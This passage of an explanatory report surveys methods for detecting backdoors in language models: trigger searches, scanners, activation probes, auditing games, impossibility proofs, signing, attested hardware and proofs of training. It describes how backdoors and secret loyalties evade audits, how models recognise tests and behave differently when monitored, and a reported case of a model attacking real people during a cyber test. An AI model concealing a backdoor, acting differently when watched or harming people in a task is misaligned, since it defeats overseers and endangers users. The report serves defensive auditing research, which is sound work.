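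### A benchmark of backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues introduced a benchmark designed to answer that question in *ToxScreen*, a paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. With the trigger present, some models stopped refusing harmful requests or labelled dangerous requests as safe, while others became hostile in tone or disparaged a particular person.

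Defenders had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for. They didn't know the trigger or whether the model had a backdoor at all, and they had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a blog post that defenders need to know which behaviour to look for, because a model has countless harmless responses to particular phrases. An instruction to answer in Spanish, for example, works much like a backdoor, but defenders don't care about it because it isn't malicious.

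The most successful search was also the simplest, and it needed only the ability to send inputs. It sampled about 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at random from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, which produced roughly 3.6 million answers for one model. It then ranked the candidates by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

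Hughes and colleagues conclude that the search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works. That seems to overstate what the search can do, because they had put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each one at the position used in training. A complete scan of the vocabulary would include any one-token trigger, but not a trigger that is a phrase or a situation.

Even with this help, the search failed on some models. On one, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. On another, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also made the model label harmful requests as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish it from them. Methods that used the weights to construct a trigger never recovered the real one, and instead found jailbreaks that would work without any backdoor. A different analysis of the weights recovered 42% of the triggers.

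It was easier to notice that something was odd about a model. Many of the backdoored models became easy to jailbreak in general, and scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to about ten points. But Hughes and colleagues measured those shifts against clean versions of the same models, which their defenders did not have. And being easy to jailbreak is only weak evidence of a backdoor, since CAISI found the same fault in DeepSeek's models without alleging that anyone had planted it.

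These backdoors did not meet Srivastava's assumption of perfect concealment. A trigger based on Joe Biden also worked with the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A tester using matched prompts could have found it by trying any of several politicians. However, Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors crude, and expect a defence that fails on them to fail on better ones too. A defence's success on crude backdoors is weaker evidence of how it would perform on better ones. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, also question whether detectors that score well on standard benchmarks will work on backdoors in real use.

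The conference abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably finds the backdoor. This summary is more cautious than the full paper's, and fairer. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that models with a narrow secret loyalty could pass black-box audits.

### When the model suspects a test

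All of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in real use. Capable models increasingly notice signs of a test, such as invented company data or an obstacle that seems too convenient. If a model behaves well because of those signs, the test itself hides the bad behaviour, and thousands more tests with the same signs won't reveal it. In Srivastava's terms, the switch is almost always off in testing and may be on in use.

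Suppose a test would catch a malicious model 90% of the time if the model didn't recognise it. If the model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches it only 18% of the time. A clean result would then be nearly as likely from a malicious model as from a benign one. Redwood Research similarly argues that nobody should expect an audit to catch models that can notice it and conceal their misconduct.

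The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

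How easily models recognise a test depends on how the testers build it. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described a set-up that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. In another assessment, which included Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model could reliably tell tests from real use when asked. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it.

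Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act on an awareness of being tested, using tools that read their internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, a judge model linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the tested model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how far to discount a good result.

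Test results may also be biased against the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because of their reasoning about what the tests measured. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

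Bad behaviour in a test is evidence against a model, even if the model says it thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model. It is much weaker evidence that the developer wanted the model to attack anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

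Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic material. OpenAI replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has another model continue from the same point. Even then, an inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can reveal the test. Buyers have an advantage because they can run the model on their own tasks and systems, as CrowdStrike advises companies to do with coding assistants. They can also use the matched-prompt method to check whether the model reacts to signs of a test, by giving it the same task with and without them. If its behaviour changes, its good results in recognisable tests deserve less trust. If its behaviour stays the same, it may still react to signs that weren't in the prompts.

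## Inspecting the weights and the limits of what they show

Besides sending prompts, a buyer who can download a model's weights can search the model for a trigger, read its internal activity while it runs, or compare it with the published version that its developer started from. None of this requires the supplier's cooperation, so the buyer can investigate even when they suspect the supplier.

### A scanner that looks for triggers

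In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for backdoors in language models. It relies on the observation in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) that backdoored models strongly memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner needs the weights, but the inspector doesn't have to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model.

The scanner first tries to make the model leak those examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue writing. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A backdoored model often reproduces whole training examples, including the trigger.

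The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaks. It groups similar outputs, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and takes those from the largest group.

In the third step it cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few simple questions, and gives it a score:

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. *H* is the entropy of the model's output, the sum of −*p* log *p* over all possible next tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. It falls to zero when one token has a probability of 1. *D* is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is in the prompt, so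 it is low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The Greek letters are coefficients that the inspector sets. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals, since a low total is suspicious.

Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they made themselves, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, the phrase the scanner found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Most misses happened because the scanner did not extract the real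 trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it in the top ten.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same arithmetic that applies to clean test results, a result from so few models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, so a site that hosts thousands of models would need a much larger trial before relying on the scanner.

Triggers are imprecise, which gives the inspector one advantage. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so reconstructing part of the trigger is often enough to expose the backdoor.

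The scanner covers a fairly narrow kind of backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed or nearly fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that backdoors with open-ended responses are harder to detect and recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The study did not cover triggers that depend on context. The scanner's last step also needs a measure of the bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built measures only for fixed replies and insecure code. Checking for something else, such as slanted financial advice, would require a new measure.

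*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published trigger scanner outside that range, on 18 models whose bias appeared whenever they did a certain task, without any special phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. But the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed the bias.

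In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found one token of a backdoor's trigger by analysing the weights without running the model, but also showed that an attacker who prepared for the method could defeat it completely. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases related to a trigger. On a model whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would learn from these phrases what to suspect and could then write better tests.

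### Reading the model's activity

Before a model produces any text, it turns the input into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that an inspector trains to recognise a pattern in these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes distinguished prompts that would set off a backdoor from prompts that wouldn't, scoring above 99%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers built the probes using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

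The result is impressive, but a probe can respond to a trigger only when the trigger is in the model's input. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model already in use than to inspecting one before purchase, because an inspector who never enters the trigger will never see the probe respond.

An inspector who finds where a model detects a trigger has not necessarily found what makes the model act on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained small models to switch from English to French or German when they met a trigger, then split their activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. An inspector who disabled the wrong feature could mistakenly believe they had repaired the model.

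Comparing a suspect model with its base version narrows the search to whatever changed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which an AI agent compared activations from before and after extra training, and inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that only asked questions. The comparison helps most when a stranger has modified a well-known model, and much less when the suspected developer also made the base version, because the behaviour may be in both.

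### Six years of TrojAI

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The programme started work in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published its results in January 2026 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

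The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is quick and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but in large models the oddities become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that would cause it. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

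The detectors' best scores didn't always carry over to other models. In a 2024 round on language models, the leading detectors from four teams each separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. When testers tried the four on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In the same kind of trial in an earlier round, on question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy. But Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to overfit, meaning that they learned the peculiarities of one round's models and did worse on others. An inspector examining an unknown model from an unknown developer can't tell whether a detector will stay accurate on it.

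TrojAI also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans and say they make the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear. Natural trojans caused false alarms throughout the programme. Microsoft also warns that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

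Natural trojans may be the programme's most important finding for judging a developer's intentions. Even a correct detection shows only that some input makes the model misbehave. A strange phrase that reliably produces one exact sentence is hard to explain as an accident, but a topic that makes the model's code somewhat worse could easily be accidental.

By the end of the programme, Reese and colleagues regarded large language models as an unsolved security problem. The programme had not covered reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion weights, and these are the systems that buyers now most want to check.

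### Games for auditors

Scanners look for triggers, but a secret loyalty may not have one. An auditing game tests whether inspectors can find a hidden behaviour of any kind. One group trains a model to have the behaviour, and others investigate the model without being told what the behaviour is.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the aim. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast this with another 2025 game, in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

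A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the players with an AI agent and built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. All 56 models had extra training to stop them from disclosing their hidden behaviour.

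The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses the agent could make at the end was right. This is a generous standard, because an inspector who gave a buyer one correct accusation and nine false ones would not be much help.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
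| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

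The three most successful tools change how the agent prompts the model rather than looking inside it, and they worked well on some subtle behaviours. When the target biased toward Anthropic had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Anyone who has the weights can use these tools, but a vendor's online service may not allow them.

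Tools that read or alter activations did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent perform slightly worse. The honesty tool often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued false leads. In other cases, the agent misread the evidence. One model cheated on programming tests, and a tool showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking the model general questions about puzzles and code.

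On the hardest group of models, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned their behaviour from examples of it, while the easier models had learned from documents describing it. An inspector doesn't know which method a malicious developer used, so the average across all 56 models is a poor guide to the chance of catching a malicious model.

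*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a higher success rate with an add-on that trains a model to describe the behaviours it has learned. In the paper's own comparison on the same benchmark, the add-on reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads activations. The gain is small, but the approach is promising because it doesn't rely on the agent to interpret raw internal data.

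A better score for a white-box tool can also be misleading because, as *Pando* (2026) points out, the tool may only be helping the investigator ask better questions. When the models in *Pando*'s tests explained their decisions truthfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every white-box method. A developer with something to hide would presumably not supply a model that explains its decisions truthfully.

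It is also unclear how well any of these results apply to behaviour that developed over a model's whole training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about auditing games in general, because researchers plant the behaviours through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than real ones.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

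Better tools will not find every backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that a malicious trainer can plant statistically undetectable backdoors in a large class of deep feedforward networks. This means that backdoored and honest networks are so alike overall that no test can reliably tell them apart, even with access to all the weights and unlimited computing power. The paper also proved that nobody without the trainer's secret can efficiently find the inputs that exploit these backdoors, assuming that a problem called learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

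The first proofs of this kind, in 2022, covered relatively simple models, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) has since given a proof for image classifiers.

Theorists have responded by giving the defender an easier task. One approach is to check only whether the current input triggers a backdoor, rather than whether the model contains one.

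*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest function *f*, which answers yes or no to any input, and decides how common each input will be. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker produces a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see exactly how the function works.

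The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the roles of the honest and backdoored functions, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing, the defender can take a small random sample of inputs, note the function's answers to them, and use a learning method to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The sample has to be small so that it probably contains none of the inputs that the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. The best achievable chance of winning is

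max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender loses roughly one game in a thousand, give or take that constant. If *d* is a million, the formula no longer promises anything better than a coin toss.

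Real defenders have limited computing power, but Christiano and colleagues prove that they can still win whenever the class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. For polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include most practical computations, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

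### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. Suppose a user wants 30 + 40. Instead of asking directly, the user picks a random number, say 13, asks for 30 + 13 and 40 − 13, and then asks for the sum of the two answers, which cancels out the random number. All three steps succeed about 61% of the time, so a user who repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer will almost certainly get the right one, without having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

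Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a tax authority that buys a fraud-detection model from a dishonest supplier. The model is accurate overall, but the supplier can get chosen tax returns approved. The authority's software would query the model on other, random-looking returns and use those answers to work out the answer for the suspicious return. This works because the supplier can't corrupt many answers without making the model noticeably less accurate.

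The method guarantees that the cleaned-up answers will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, though a particular answer may still be wrong. It needs no access to the weights and doesn't rely on the supplier being honest. However, the correct answers must follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear one, because the software has to work out one answer from others.

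The two defences protect against different attackers. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker decide which inputs are common but pick the trigger at random. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but assume that the task is honest. The second attacker is more like a supplier who wants to harm a particular customer, since someone planting a political backdoor would choose the trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from Christiano's group at ARC, explains that the group studied the game partly as a model of an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, and accepts that the analogy limits what the results show.

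None of these theorems is about the kind of language model a company would buy today. The impossibility results show that a sufficiently skilled developer could hide some kinds of backdoor in some kinds of network. They don't show that ordinary attackers know how to do this, or that any model on sale contains such a backdoor. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe makes a network treat very different inputs as almost the same, which is very different from making a coding assistant sabotage one customer. The crude backdoors in the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues often produced telltale signs, and Microsoft's scanner caught most of the backdoors it was designed to find.

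The positive results are just as limited. No simple formula determines whether code is secure or a summary is fair, so nobody can yet clean a language model the way Goldwasser and colleagues clean a fraud detector. Reese and colleagues say that defenders who try to remove a backdoor can't be certain the model is clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one form of it made them harder to detect.

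### What a perfect scan would leave open

Even a scanner that listed everything a model would do in every situation could not show whether DeepSeek-R1's insecure code was sabotage or a side effect, because either could produce the same weights.

A trigger that someone planted on purpose may still be innocent. Developers sometimes add a secret phrase that produces a distinctive reply so that they can later prove a model is theirs, a practice called fingerprinting. Microsoft says its scanner may miss these triggers. Even if a scanner found one, the inspector would have to ask the developer what it was for.

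A scan would also reveal nothing about the operator, because the hospital security team's copy of a model would give the same result as the criminal gang's.

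## Checking how a system was built and by whom

An auditor with DeepSeek-R1's complete training data could probably tell whether its developer meant it to write worse code for Uyghur groups or whether this was a side effect of training it to satisfy Chinese censors. Both could have produced the same weights, but the training data would differ. Deliberate sabotage would probably have needed examples that paired Uyghur groups with insecure code, and someone would have had to write them and add them to the data. If the developer only wanted to satisfy the censors, the examples would have been political questions with approved answers, and none would have contained code.

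Records can also clear a developer of planting a backdoor. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek trained R1 on that text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. An inspector who found this backdoor in the weights might have blamed DeepSeek, but a record of each training document's source would have shown that the text came from a public website.

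### What an auditor would ask for

A model's provenance is the record of its data, its training, any later changes and the people responsible. Someone can falsify any part of that record.

| Record | What it can reveal | How somebody could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with the source and date of each item | Planted examples, and whether they came from a website, a contractor or an employee | Leave the planted examples out of the auditor's copy |
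| Training code and settings | A stage of training that nobody declared | Hand over code that differs from the code that ran |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | When a behaviour first appeared | Train a clean model separately and supply its checkpoints |
| Log of changes to data and filters | Who added a file or weakened a filter | Rewrite or backdate the entries |
| Approvals | Who knew about a change and allowed it | Use a colleague's account, or find an accomplice |
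| Internal test results | Whether the developer knew of a fault before release | Leave out the bad results |

A developer can use hashes to make later changes to these records easy to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry breaks the chain, because its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind, which links the hash of the data to the hashes of the starting and finished models. An auditor can confirm that the entries are intact and consistent, but not that the training happened as recorded. The chain would stop a company from rewriting its history after an incident, but not from logging false entries all along.

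Someone other than the developer can keep the record of how a system was built. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that observes each run and signs a list of what went into the model. Customers can't run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the list. This restriction rules out most serious AI development, and the platform is only a proof of concept.

### Protecting a developer from its own staff

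*AI Integrity*, by Banerjee and Aarne, is mainly about the risk that compromised models pose to the US government. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because the model does worse on ordinary tests. They divide subversion into political bias, backdoors and secret loyalties. Political bias is the easiest of these to find, since it appears whenever a tester asks about politics, and a sophisticated secret loyalty would be the hardest.

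The main way to carry out either attack is to poison the training data. An outsider can put material on public websites but can't be sure it will get past the developer's filters. An insider can study the filters first and can reach the smaller private datasets that developers use late in training. Somebody could also replace the finished weights.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning very little of its training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough for models with up to 13 billion weights. To get that much past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that a very large model might train on, so an auditor who reads a random sample of the data is unlikely to see any poisoned text.

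They propose several safeguards during development:

- Developers should record the source and date of each document, and which model wrote any synthetic text.
- They should keep data in storage that prevents later changes, and log every filter they apply to it.
- More than one person should have to approve a change to the data or filters, or the release of a model.
- Staff should occasionally plant known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them.
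- The company should regularly compare the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version.

A full training history would include the weights before and after every training step, which would probably take far too much storage. Training also doesn't repeat exactly, so an auditor who reruns it may get a slightly different model and be unable to rule out foul play. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would slow developers down, and that companies won't adopt the measures widely until they are easier to use.

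Nearly all of these safeguards protect an honest company from an intruder or a disloyal employee, but they are much weaker against the people who run it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Requiring two approvals achieves little if both approvers answer to the executive who wants the backdoor. If an outsider suspects the company itself, they need evidence that the company couldn't have produced alone.

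### Signed files and the fake Privacy Filter

A digital signature shows who published a file. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, explains how this works for models. The developer's training system proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The system signs the hashes of the model's files and enters the signature in a public log. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, checks the signature against them, and checks that the certificate names the expected publisher. A company can also check the log for anything an employee has signed in its name without permission.

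An impostor on Hugging Face showed why this matters. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Its Hugging Face address was openai/privacy-filter. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the impostor, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had appeared by early May.

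The security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the second repository on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) says that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, but added an instruction to run a script included in the download. The script printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity. The function instead fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

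The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names following one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face has since removed the fake.

If OpenAI had signed the real model, anyone who checked the fake for OpenAI's signature would have caught it before running the script, because the attackers couldn't get a certificate in OpenAI's name, even though they could copy a description. Users would have had to check the name on the signature, since the attackers could have validly signed the fake as Open-OSS. Testing the model's answers or scanning its weights would have missed the attack, because the malicious code was in the script.

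Signing a model is easy with existing tools. Sigstore's tool takes one command to sign a model and another to check the signature. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the tool, says that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the underlying standard. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking signatures at download is still manual. People who overlooked the name "Open-OSS" probably wouldn't have run a separate check either, so it would help more if Hugging Face and similar sites checked signatures automatically.

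The model that people use may also differ from the one its developer signed. Many people who run models on their own computers use a compressed copy, usually made by a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that a dishonest third party can add a backdoor during compression and still validly sign the result. It is better to repeat the compression and check whether it produces an identical file. Of the 198 heavily downloaded repositories of compressed models that Liu and Tsai examined, none recorded everything needed to do this. For four of them, they worked out two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. The obstacle therefore seems to be mostly poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix.

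Even an exact match shows only that whoever compressed the model did so honestly. If the original developer planted a backdoor, a faithful copy will contain it. Sharif has drafted a specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force that would extend signatures to the training data and to each of a model's outputs, but it isn't a standard yet. Even then, signatures would identify who vouches for something but not what that party intends. A hostile government could sign its own backdoored model, just as the operator of a malicious agent can sign its web requests.

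### Attested hardware

Some chips can report what software they are running in a way the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to fake. They do this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software loaded into the environment when it starts, then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider compares the signed hash with the hash of a program they have already inspected.

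To train a model this way, a developer could load an agreed program and the hash of the declared data. The environment would check the data against the hash and sign the finished weights. An auditor would then know that the program and data had produced the model, but would still have to read the program and data to find out whether they were harmless.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the same technique for testing. A developer's model and an auditor's tests run together in a sealed environment that keeps both confidential. The hardware certifies which model and tests produced the result, so the developer can't secretly substitute a better-behaved model. The prototype was slow and expensive, largely because it ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI systems normally use.

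On newer chips, this slows computation much less. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with the protection on and off. With the protection on, using a model was about 1% to 3% slower if the software was configured well, and training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had still described the technology as limited to one GPU at a time. But the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs spread over many machines, and the benchmark covered only one machine. Attestation is therefore practical now for checking which model a supplier is running or for modest amounts of extra training, but apparently not yet for the whole training of a leading model.

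Asad and Grunseid also assumed that the hardware was secure. Other researchers have extracted the secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to pass NVIDIA's checks while the work ran outside the protected area. This is a serious weakness when the suspect is the developer, who may own the machines and have long, unsupervised access to them.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. The developer first commits to the training data and the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, which prevents later substitutions without revealing the contents. The developer then writes each training step as a set of equations and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed data and weights satisfy them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights.

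A valid proof shows that the declared procedure, applied to the committed data, produced the model. It doesn't show that the data was harmless, but an auditor can ask about that too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors request further calculations on the committed data and model. For example, an auditor could ask how many training documents mention a particular agency.

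Proofs of training take too long to be practical for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, a week of training would take about 19 years to prove on the same hardware.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving how the finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model refuses dangerous requests. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the committed model's score on those questions without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for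 models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times don't depend on how long the original training lasted.

This order prevents a developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. But as in any black-box test, a backdoored model would pass if none of the questions contained its trigger.

A third approach is to record the training and repeat parts of it. *OVIG* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, in which the developer saves intermediate versions of the model so that a verifier can rerun selected steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the resources this requires. Their software fingerprints the data and the model at each step, links the signed entries in a chain, and repeats a random selection of steps to check whether the results match.

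If the software repeats each step with probability *p*, and the developer used undeclared data in *k* steps, the chance that it repeats none of those steps is (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, a developer would escape detection 99% of the time after cheating in one step, 37% of the time after cheating in 100, and less than 1% of the time after cheating in 500. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, repeating 1% of steps almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it for effective poisoning, but they had spread that data evenly over the run.

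The record added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory for a model with two billion weights. That makes it practical for academic groups and smaller developers, though leading models are far larger. The working version also assumes that a dishonest developer can't copy or alter the disguised program that signs the entries, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. A well-funded developer might be able to, so the guarantee against such a developer is much weaker than it is in theory.

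I expect replay to become useful first, because its overhead is already tolerable and it addresses lies about what went into the model, which matter most. An auditor cannot use any of the three approaches to learn why a developer chose the data.

### Auditors inside the company

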